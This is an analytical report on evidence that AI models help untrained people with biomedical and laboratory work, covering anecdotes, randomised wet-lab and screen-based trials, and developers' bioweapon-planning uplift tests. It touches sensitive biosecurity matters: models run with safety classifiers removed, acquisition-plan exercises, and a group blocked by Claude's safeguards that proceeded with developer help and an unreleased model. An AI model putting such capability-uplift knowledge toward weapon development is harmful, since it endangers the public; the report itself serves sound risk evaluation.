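People who do speak publicly can also choose when. In Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the Cancer Journey*, a father explains how he used AI during his son's cancer treatment. He recorded the episode after tests showed that his son would very probably be cured, and said, "I really wanted to get to this milestone before sharing". He doubted that he would have recorded it if the prognosis had been worse. If other parents feel the same way, listeners will hear mostly from families whose children are recovering.

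AI companies choose their examples too. OpenAI's *From Terminal to Turnaround* advertises a talk about Sid Sijbrandij, co-founder of the software company GitLab, who used ChatGPT to help track and understand his bone cancer after standard treatments ran out. The title clearly presents his case as a story of recovery. Sijbrandij approached the problem as an engineer and worked with a partner, and an OpenAI researcher introduced them both, according to OpenAI's transcript. Huxiu adds that reporters want readers and that social media platforms promote emotional content, so a striking success gets extra publicity at every stage.

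AI incident databases are a limited source of the missing failures because they depend largely on news coverage and their labels can mislead. OECD's *Australian Techie Uses AI to Develop Cancer Vaccine for Dog* lists Rosie's treatment as an "AI incident", so anyone who counted incidents to estimate failures would include it. The entry's AI-generated explanation describes the effect on her health as good but still classes it as a harm.

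### Three obstacles to inferring uplift

The first obstacle is that these projects, like Rosie's case, lack a baseline. People have to guess what would have happened without AI, and their guesses tend to follow their opinion of it. Citrini writes that its group had "no chance" of designing a working molecule without AI. Huxiu thinks Christou would have got the same answer by asking a few more doctors. Either could be right, but they haven't tested their claims.

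Citrini's guess is easy to believe if the alternative is five analysts with a search engine. But the analysts also had $200,000, enough to hire a specialist to design the proteins. Compared with hiring a specialist, using AI may have saved them time or money, or neither. The apparent size of the uplift depends on the baseline, even when everyone agrees about what happened.

It is also unclear whether the Citrini project tested the analysts' ability or Claude's. The group deliberately left as much as possible to Claude and mostly reviewed what it produced. In August, two months before the Citrini results came out, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reported that other versions of Claude had designed successful binding proteins for 14 of 15 targets. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs worked, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical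 project and 8% in the Citrini project. The targets and standards may have differed, so the lower rate doesn't mean the analysts made Claude worse. But Claude clearly supplied most of the skill, and the project may be better evidence of what Claude can do than of what analysts gain by using it.

The second obstacle is that nobody knows how many people have tried. Suppose that 50,000 people a year attempt some difficult biomedical project, and that without AI one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. (Both numbers are invented.) The expected number of successes is

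50,000 × 1/10,000 = 5.

If all 50,000 people start using a chatbot and it makes no difference, there will still be about five successes a year. Each will be a true story of someone who used a chatbot and achieved something remarkable. A reporter who finds all five, and none of the roughly 49,995 failures, will have what looks like a trend.

Even an accurate count of successes could easily fail to show that a chatbot had doubled everyone's chances. With an average of five successes a year, luck alone would produce anything from one to ten in about 98% of years. Doubling everyone's chances would raise the average to ten, but the count would still be ten or lower in about 58% of years.

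The number of attempts also determines how much a single success reveals about whether AI helps. With 50,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.3% if AI does nothing and almost exactly 100% if AI makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, so hearing of a success provides almost no evidence of uplift. With only 50 attempts, the chance is about 0.5% without uplift and about 5% with the tenfold uplift, so hearing of a success is fairly good evidence that AI helps.

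AI could also increase the number of attempts. If chatbots persuaded twice as many people to try, with the same chance of success, there would be twice as many successes without anyone becoming more capable. That would still be an effect of AI, and perhaps an important one. Conyngham's project began with questions to ChatGPT, and he might never have started without it. But a list of successes can't show whether AI led more people to try or improved their chances once they did.

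The third obstacle is selection, meaning that the cases people hear about differ from the ones they don't. Selection affects whose successes get noticed as well as the ratio of successes to failures. A founder with a large following and contacts at AI companies is more likely to get noticed than a retired bus driver with the same result. So Huxiu's finding that the famous cases involve unusual people is partly to be expected, whatever AI does for everyone else. Ordinary people may be failing at these projects, or succeeding at smaller ones that nobody reports.

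Selection also happens inside a project. Yao and his father tested PAC-832 alongside dozens of related compounds, and in Yao's words it "came out on top". This is a legitimate way to choose a compound, and drug companies do the same. But test results depend partly on luck, and the compound with the best score out of dozens was probably luckier than most. Its score is likely to fall when someone tests it again, so a new experiment on PAC-832 would be better evidence than the original comparison.

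Citrini did better here, because readers can see that 194 of the 211 tested proteins missed the standard. The group also planned from the start to write about the experiment and expected to learn from it, "failure or success". That makes it less likely that the story reached the public only because the experiment went well, although Anthropic might have been less keen to publish a failure.

Lay-led projects would be much easier to learn from if more people announced them before knowing the result. Medical researchers already register clinical trials in advance, which makes it harder for disappointing results to go unreported. A similar register for lay-led projects would show how many of those listed failed, though it would miss people who never signed up and wouldn't provide a baseline.

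### What a single case does establish

Individual cases are still useful, because one genuine success proves that something is possible. Conyngham's project shows that a person without training in biology can direct the making of a personalised cancer vaccine and get it injected. This is true even if the vaccine did nothing for Rosie.

Trials compare p1, the success rate with AI, with p0, the rate without it. A success with AI shows that p1 is above zero, but not how large it is or whether it is higher than p0.

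A success also proves only what is possible under the conditions in which it happened. The Citrini project proves that a group with almost no scientific training can obtain proteins that bind to a toxin, given a budget of $200,000, Anthropic's help and an unreleased model. The group first tried to work from their own office with the public version of Claude, but its safeguards stopped them, so the project doesn't prove that they could have succeeded that way. Yao's work shows that a trained computational biologist can make new compounds in a garage, but it is little evidence of what people who have never studied biology could do.

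Failures can also prove that something is possible. The bromide case shows that someone can consult a chatbot about diet and end up seriously ill, but not how often this happens or whether chatbots make it more common.

One well-documented success is enough to refute a developer's argument that its model is safe because untrained people can't complete a certain task. If the developer argues only that success is very rare, a few successes can't settle the question until someone finds out how many people tried.

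## A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Measuring uplift requires counting failures as well as successes, both with AI and without it. Hong and colleagues did this in the summer of 2025 with 153 novices in a laboratory, half of whom had access to leading AI models. Their study is the largest public trial of whether AI helps untrained people do physical laboratory work. Novices with AI were no more likely to finish the main set of tasks than those with only the internet, but so few in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

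### How the trial worked

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Participants came in for four hours a day, five days a week, for 39 sessions. They received hourly pay and a bonus at the end.

The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and 84% scored 10 or lower on a 30-point survey of laboratory experience. They were not representative of the public, though. Half came from biological fields, and about a third from other sciences, engineering or mathematics. The 127 who took a test of non-verbal reasoning averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100.

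An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI. The AI group could switch freely among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At the start, these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the trial ended. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, so participants didn't face the kind of obstacle that stopped the Citrini group from using the public version of Claude.

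Hong and colleagues took several precautions to keep the internet-only control group from using AI. Everyone worked on laptops and phones supplied for the study. For the internet group, firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Neither group could use email or messaging, post on forums, or study at home. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them didn't change any of the conclusions.

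The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring how much of a genetic molecule a sample contained. The organisers told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it. The only training they gave was in safety, plus a four-hour course on using AI that everyone took before being assigned to a group. Participants had to find a method, choose materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.

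Cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production made up the *core sequence*, which resembles the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary outcome, the main result used to judge the trial, was whether a person completed all three. Hong and colleagues *pre-registered* this choice by filing it before the trial began. Pre-registration makes it harder to check many outcomes and then present the most striking one as the original target.

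After the trial, the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production because the supplies they had provided made the original one unrealistic. They also switched to a statistical test that suits small numbers of successes. They made both changes before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen them to favour one group. Participants went by code names such as "Wise Wolf", and two couriers who had no part in the scoring collected their samples.

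The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to a METR post by one of its authors. The money came from the Packard Foundation, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body. The last two each had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, though Hong and colleagues write that funders had no authority over the design.

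### What happened

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
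| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
| Measuring a genetic molecule | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

The P value is the probability of getting a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when P is below 0.05. None of these results is statistically significant, although the AI group did better on four of the five tasks.

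Cell culture came closest to showing a benefit from AI. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues conclude that AI improved cell culture performance. They're probably right, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Excluding people who attended too few sessions can undo the balance created by randomisation, since AI may have affected who stayed. The test was also one-sided, so it checked only for a benefit from AI. A test that also allowed for harm would give a P value roughly twice as large. The researchers also tested four individual tasks without adjusting for the added chance of a false positive.

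The higher success rate in virus production doesn't count as a separate benefit either. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt it, and more people in the AI group did. Of the participants who succeeded at cell culture, 14 of 53 with AI (26%) and 9 of 42 without it (21%) went on to produce virus. So about half of the apparent advantage came from cell culture. Hong and colleagues warn that participants chose which tasks to work on and that the tasks became available at different times, which makes the results for individual tasks hard to interpret.

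People with AI also tended to get further on tasks they didn't finish. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for every step except the last one in DNA assembly, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed it. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17 steps.) These 21 results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a group that starts well will tend to lead on the later steps too. In a statistical model that accounted for how far each person got, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

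Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model that treats the tasks as related, so that a benefit on one makes a benefit on the others more plausible. The model also allows for differences in skill between participants. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%. For the core sequence, the model's estimate was 1.32, even though the observed ratio was 0.79, because the model also used results from the tasks where the AI group had done better.

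The pooled analysis gives the trial's best single estimate, but that estimate is shaky. The researchers hadn't originally planned to pool the results and did so because there were so few successes. Five tasks are also a small sample for generalising to a "typical" one.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't "no effect"

The confidence interval for the core sequence runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. If two more people with AI had finished, their rate would have risen from 5.2% to 7.8%, and AI would have looked slightly helpful instead of slightly harmful.

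The difference between the groups was 1.4 percentage points in favour of the internet, with a confidence interval from 9.9 points in favour of the internet to 6.9 points in favour of AI. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they expected AI to add more than 21 points. The data are hard to reconcile with a gain near that size.

The trial is good evidence that these models did not give these participants a large uplift on the core sequence, but it could not reliably detect or rule out a small one. A gain of three percentage points is well within the range the data allow, and would mean 300 extra successes in 10,000 attempts.

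### How the trial ended up too small

Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size using pilot simulations, which suggested that 18.8% of people would complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4% would with it. Detecting a gap this wide with 90% power takes about 75 people per group, and they recruited slightly more.

The success rates assumed for the internet group were much too high for two of the three core tasks. For DNA assembly, the assumed rate was 58.5% and the actual rate was 18%. For virus production, the rates were 42% and 12%. The assumed rate for cell culture was 53%, close to the actual 55%, although the paper elsewhere describes the cell culture rate as much higher than anticipated. Because a participant had to pass all three tasks, the two overestimates were enough to make the forecast for the whole sequence nearly three times too high.

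Other people made similar mistakes. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 people who predicted the outcome before the results were in. Their median forecast was a completion rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists did worst, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, did best with 8% and 16%, but even they expected AI to double the completion rate. The groups were small, so the ranking could be partly luck. The virologists' error could also be explained by their experience, since people who have done something for years often forget how hard it was to learn.

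If the median forecasts had been right, a trial of this size would have had about a 70% chance of detecting the difference. Its actual chance was much lower because only 6.6% of the internet group finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had nearly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 12% (an odds ratio of 2), the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Even for a rise to about 17% (an odds ratio of 3), the chance was only 73%.

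Restoring the planned 90% power for an odds ratio of 2 would take roughly 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as took part. Easier tasks would require fewer people, because a trial of a given size can detect smaller relative gains when the baseline success rate is closer to 50%. This is why cell culture produced the clearest result. But a trial of easy tasks provides less evidence about whether AI helps people with hard ones, which matter most for misuse.

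### How people used the models

Participants with AI access sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Some hardly used the models, while the heaviest user generated 1.4 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Four in ten never uploaded an image, such as a photograph of a failed experiment.

Heavier users weren't significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple rule that more AI use means better results. But the estimate was so uncertain that the data are compatible with heavy use more than doubling the odds of success. People who are stuck also tend to ask more questions, so the models could have helped heavy users a lot without making them more likely to succeed than lighter users.

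A participant's own ability seems to have mattered more. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test had nearly twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture. People who succeeded at one task also tended to succeed at others. Nine people in the trial succeeded at both DNA assembly and virus production, compared with the four or so expected if success at one were unrelated to success at the other.

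Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that video conveys tacit knowledge better than text does. This is plausible, but the results don't clearly support it. AI seemed to help most with cell culture, which depends heavily on tacit knowledge. The AI group did worse only on DNA assembly, part of which people can do on a screen. The transcripts partly explain this. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but the models often gave them wrong answers about DNA assembly. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group did, but wasn't noticeably quicker to ask for the right ones.

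Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI became less confident that it was helping them, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped. The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the AI users hadn't simply had a worse time. The groups' results also stayed close together as their impressions of AI diverged. This is a reason for caution about the success stories, which rest on similar impressions.

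### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, draws on the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It considerably weakens one interpretation of the trial, that novices will keep failing however good the models get because AI can supply information but not manual skill. The analysis looks closely at DNA assembly. Participants first had to plan what to assemble and how, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then carry out the plan by hand.

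By Rodriguez and colleagues' count, only 29 of the 77 people with AI had a plan that could have worked. They found that many people had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and had then used the wrong ones. In the original analysis, 60 people requested materials and 56 of those requests counted as correct. Since only 12 people succeeded, the manual work appeared to be the problem. But 12 successes out of 29 workable plans is 41%, a respectable rate for novices doing difficult manual work.

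The 41% figure probably overstates how often the average participant would carry out a workable plan, because people who found one may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But if a better model had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had carried it out, about 25 would have succeeded, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This is an optimistic guess, but it shows how much of the disappointing result could have come from bad advice.

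Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that the older models performed much worse with poorly written prompts. Both findings suggest that a repeat of the trial would find more uplift, but they don't prove it, because participants would still have to ask the model, believe its answer and follow it.

### What the authors say the trial can't show

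Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their trial was simpler than a real project. Participants didn't have to find a laboratory or obtain supplies, they worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project, and the DNA assembly was simpler than it often is in practice. Passing all five tasks therefore wouldn't show that someone could set up a laboratory and complete a whole project alone. These simplifications applied to both groups, so they matter more for the success rates than for the comparison between the groups. But AI might help more or less with finding suppliers and planning a long project than with the tasks in the trial.

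The authors also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants had only eight weeks and a short course in using AI, and they had no specialised biology software. The METR post adds that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

The age of the models is now the most obvious limitation. According to METR's post, four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. By December 2026, the models that participants mainly used were close to or more than a year and a half old. Even so, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relied on this trial for its account of laboratory uplift. It contrasted the result with the fourfold gain in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based tasks.

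### Other laboratory trials

The other published comparison is much smaller. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues describe a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Three of the five with AI completed a three-day task at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time.

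The pilot is more useful for its observations. In early sessions, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. They found it distracting, and it often told them to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The text-based o1 seemed to fix this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

The UK's AI Security Institute found in internal studies that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to a model, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues, because some of their novices also succeeded with AI. It also isn't a measure of uplift without success rates for novices with and without a model.

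Active Site has since recruited for two more eight-week laboratory rounds, from 26 June to 21 August and from 24 September to 20 November 2026. For the summer round, the job advertisement *Research Protocol Technician* sought people with minimal biology experience. Another, *Summer Humanities Fellow*, set a limit of two weeks' laboratory experience, close to the 2025 limit. If many humanities students joined, the participants may be nearer to ordinary laypeople than the 2025 group was. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, has a page titled *Active Site* that describes a possible project using data from the "2026 study" to predict how the same participants would have done with a different model. No results from either round had appeared by early December.

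Parry and colleagues showed the 2025 results to the people who had tried to predict the first trial. The forecasters' median prediction was then that 7% of people with AI would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. They may have overcorrected. Their first forecasts had been far too optimistic, which gave them an obvious reason to be cautious, and they made the new ones before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how often wrong advice had held participants back.

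The forecasters in the same survey also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Among the 65 who answered both before and after learning the trial's outcome, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, though 30 didn't change their estimate and nine raised it. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they gave a median estimate of 0.7%.

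The METR post recommends running such trials about every six months. Most of the cost is fixed, so testing an additional model on participants who are already there is fairly cheap. The first trial also provides a baseline, since it found that only about one novice in fifteen completes the core sequence with the internet alone. Planners of the next trial can use that rate to choose the tasks and the number of participants.

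## Trials on computer-based tasks and developers' own tests

AI seems to help novices far more with work done entirely on a screen than with laboratory work. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on hard biology problems as novices with only the internet. Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial the same month. Participants in the two studies used many of the same mid-2025 models, so better models can't explain the difference in results.

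### How novices did on a screen

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people in two groups. The first group was ten people, mostly from subjects such as English, film and psychology, who spent two months answering multiple-choice and short written questions. They alternated between working with and without AI, so each person served as their own control. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task and were randomly assigned to do it with or without AI.

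The eight sets of tasks also included programming problems and a design exercise in several parts. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for most multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for the design exercise. AI users could switch among models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The internet group could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries. The researchers couldn't rule out cheating, but most people doing the written questions earned an hourly wage with no bonus for right answers, so they had little reason to cheat or to try hard at a question that looked hopeless. The lack of incentive to try hard may have hurt the internet group more.

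The AI group did better on seven of the eight sets. On questions about fixing failed virology experiments, people with AI got 27.7% right and people without it got 5.1%. On one programming task, the average scores were 77.8% and 16.7%.

The exception was the 13-hour exercise, where the internet group averaged 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI lost its advantage here because the organisers had given everyone the most important published paper on the subject, so nobody had to search for it. If so, much of AI's benefit in the other exercises may have come from helping people find information. But only about 15 people did the 13-hour exercise, so the evidence is weak.

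People with AI were also more confident, but when they said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 45% of the time. The figure for the internet group was 35%. Around nine in ten AI users gave no sign that the models' safeguards had caused them difficulty.

### What the figure of 4.16 measures

The accuracy ratio in this trial, which is the share of answers that were right with AI divided by the share that were right without it, was probably closer to 3.5 than to 4.16. Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and 17 divided by 5 is 3.4. The headline figure of 4.16 is almost certainly an odds ratio. They label its 95% confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, as an odds ratio interval, and a rise from 5% to 18% would give an odds ratio of 4.17 and an accuracy ratio of 3.6. With a 5% baseline, the interval converts to accuracy ratios of about 2.4 to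 5.3, which is still a large gain.

Even the converted figure isn't comparable with the laboratory trial's risk ratio of 0.79 for the core sequence. The laboratory ratio is based on how many people finished three linked tasks, while the accuracy ratio is based mostly on separate answers, nearly 400 of which came from ten people. Someone who gets a quarter of the questions right instead of a twentieth raises the accuracy ratio a lot, but may still never finish a project that requires getting nearly everything right.

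Strict marking also inflates the ratio. On several of the tests, participants scored only if they picked every true statement from a list and no false ones. Suppose a question has five statements, and AI raises the chance of judging each one correctly from 55% to 70%. If the five judgements are independent, the chance of scoring rises from

0.55⁵ ≈ 5% to 0.70⁵ ≈ 17%.

People have become about 1.3 times as good at judging statements, but the accuracy ratio is 3.3. However, Zhang and colleagues also used a measure that gives partial credit, and the AI group did better on that too, so the marking alone doesn't explain the benefit in the trial.

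The baseline success rate limits how large a ratio can get. In the laboratory, 55% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so even perfect AI couldn't have produced a ratio above 1.8 on that task. With a baseline of 5%, the ratio could reach 20.

### Experts, and models working alone

Benchmark results had already suggested that models knew enough to help. The Virology Capabilities Test, which supplied the trial's virology questions, has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 36 virologists averaged 22.1% on it. Zhang and colleagues note that by 2025 the best model had outscored 94% of the experts who took the test. They also cite Justen's 2025 paper, *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*. Scores have since risen further, to 56% for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's own testing and 58% for Claude Mythos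 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

The trial tested whether novices could use that knowledge, and they largely could. Four of the benchmarks had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. The novices scored 27.7% to the experts' 22.2% on the virology test, and 41.3% to 31.0% on a test about working with human pathogens. The experts scored higher on a molecular biology test, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

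The comparison favored the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question while the experts had 15 to 30. It shows that novices with AI can outscore experts without AI on written questions when the novices have much more time. Experts with AI and 90 minutes might do better than either group.

Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices with AI. On another set of practical research questions, the best model scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%. The novices either didn't get the models' best answers or didn't accept them. Most tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deference is riskier in a real project than on a test, because a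 wrong answer may waste months of work.

Novices scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, while the best model scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended problems. But a few participants had found questions from this test posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early, so leaked questions may partly explain the result.

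### Developers' trials with people

AI developers also run uplift trials, usually to decide what safeguards a model needs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed such a trial for only one, Anthropic. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported that the group using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group.

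The 2.53 figure is a ratio of average marks, not of accuracy or completion rates. It doesn't mean that 2.53 times as many people could have carried out their plans, or that anyone could have.

Anthropic reported its 2026 trials in system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. The cards covered Claude Mythos Preview in April (Anthropic, 2026), Claude Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September. Some numbers from the April trial come from two online summaries of the card, *Section 2* and jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*.

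| Model and task | Who had the model | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, written acquisition plan | 8 to 10 contractors | Internet only | Scores 2.53 times as high |
| Mythos Preview, written virology plan | A group of participants | Internet only; an older model, Opus 4.6 | 4.3 critical failures per plan, against 11.6 with the internet and 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |
| Mythos 5, chemistry plan | 7 chemists with doctorates | 3 chemists with internet only | "Significant uplift" |
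| Mythos 5, protecting a crop from disease | 6 biologists, each paired with an AI expert | Specialists against generalists, all with AI | Two of three generalist teams beat every specialist team |
| Mythos 5.1, same kind of exercise | 5 biologists, each paired with an AI expert | Specialists against generalists, all with AI | Specialists slightly ahead |

The virology trial shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Mythos Preview cut the average number of critical failures by 7.3 compared with the internet alone, but the older model had already achieved about two-thirds of that reduction. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, which avoids the "boiling frog" problem of a baseline that rises with each new model. The newest model's added effect is its improvement over the older one, or about a third of the total reduction.

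Reducing the number of critical failures in each plan also wouldn't necessarily make more plans succeed. If one critical failure is enough to ruin the work, a plan with four fails just as a plan with twelve does. In a separate exercise with Mythos Preview, no participant produced a plan without critical shortcomings.

The groups are tiny, and with three chemists in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad performance could change the average a great deal. Most of these participants also had advanced degrees, so their results are weak evidence about novices.

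Every team in the crop-disease exercises had AI, so the exercises test whether AI closes the gap between specialists and other biologists, rather than measuring uplift in the usual sense. AI may well close that gap, since graders couldn't reliably tell which teams using Mythos 5.1 included a specialist. Graders of the Mythos 5 exercise also estimated that the plans, which took the teams 16 hours, would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but no team tried working without it. In the later exercise, seven of nine participants thought they couldn't have finished without the model. They may be right, but participants' impressions of AI in the laboratory trial differed widely from the results.

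Anthropic also asks experts to rate uplift from 0 (no more useful than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With that much disagreement, a small change in the panel could change the result.

### What OpenAI and Google report

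OpenAI's evidence on GPT-6 Astra comes mainly from questions the model answered on its own. The model's card mentions earlier laboratory uplift studies, but its discussion of biology gives no uplift ratio. Four tests measure whether the model can help with laboratory work, and Astra passed the expert-based threshold on three. OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be informative.

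One of the three passes depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. On a 60-question test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, Astra scored 63%, well below the experts' 80%. But it had declined to answer many questions fully, and OpenAI counts those as correct to avoid underestimating what the model knows, which raises the score to 90%. The two scores correspond to 38 right answers and 16 refusals. Leaving out the refused questions would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI's approach is sensible for a safety test, where the serious mistake is to overlook an ability, but it would be misleading as a measure of how much help an ordinary user gets.

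Google has published less that is relevant to uplift. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how the company used published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own judgement to identify ways the model could help someone cause severe harm. It calls the estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little data. These estimates forecast damage rather than measure how people perform. The version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page that includes an April 2026 policy update lists only Gemini 3 Pro under safety reports.

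### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check benchmark scores if a developer gives them access. SecureBio, which helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and chose its own methods. OpenAI turned off its biological content filters for the tests and supplied a version trained not to refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model outscored every human expert on all four of its knowledge benchmarks. SecureBio later tested GPT-6 Astra and measured a virology score of 57.8%, close to the 55.8% OpenAI had measured. The two scores are only roughly comparable because SecureBio and OpenAI used different versions of the model and treated refusals differently, but their closeness makes a serious error in OpenAI's figure unlikely.

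Trials with people are much harder to check. Readers of a system card see averages and selected comments, not the full plans or transcripts they would need to regrade the work. There are good reasons to keep such plans private. But MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic's judgement that the model can't replace rare weapons expertise rests mainly on exercises with people. Anthropic ran most of its tests on the model in-house. Outsiders can therefore reproduce the scores that matter least to this judgement, but must largely trust Anthropic on the rest.

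Zhang and colleagues' trial is easier to assess because they published their methods and disclosed several mistakes. Anyone can repeat the design with new participants, although some of the questions are private. Keeping them private makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers in training.

### Why the screen runs ahead of the bench

The two February trials measured different things, which explains some of the gap between their results. Some may also be chance, because so few people in the laboratory trial finished the core sequence. But AI probably helps less with laboratory work, and researchers have several explanations.

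The most common concern is tacit knowledge. OpenAI suspects that learning practical laboratory skills is one of the main obstacles for novices, and Anthropic lists tacit knowledge among the factors that make real-world risk hard to predict from tests. Hong and colleagues warn that strong scores on knowledge tests may overstate how much AI helps with physical experiments.

Models do well on written tests of tacit laboratory knowledge. On OpenAI's set of unpublished laboratory problems, which experts wrote from their own experience, GPT-6 Astra scored 48% even with refusals counted as failures. That is above the threshold of 36%, which was set at the 80th percentile of 12 experts. The result suggests that models can put more tacit knowledge into words than one might expect, but it doesn't show that a novice who reads those words can then do the work.

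Poor hands-on skills also can't explain the whole gap, because they hold back both groups. Suppose AI raises the share of people with a workable plan from 10% to 40%, and one person in five can carry out a workable plan. The completion rate then rises from 2% to 8%, a fourfold increase. The ratio would fall to about 1 only if the internet group also found good plans or the AI group failed to get them. In a later analysis, Rodriguez and colleagues found that bad plans were common in the AI group for DNA assembly, which supports the second possibility.

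Poor elicitation could explain why people with capable models ended up with bad plans. Models outperformed their users in the computer-based trial, and participants in the laboratory had only four hours of training in using AI. Anthropic's testers also found that Mythos 5 was more helpful to people with more expertise. When Anthropic's science fellows tested Mythos 5.1, they had to draw on their knowledge to ask useful questions. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried those errors forward.

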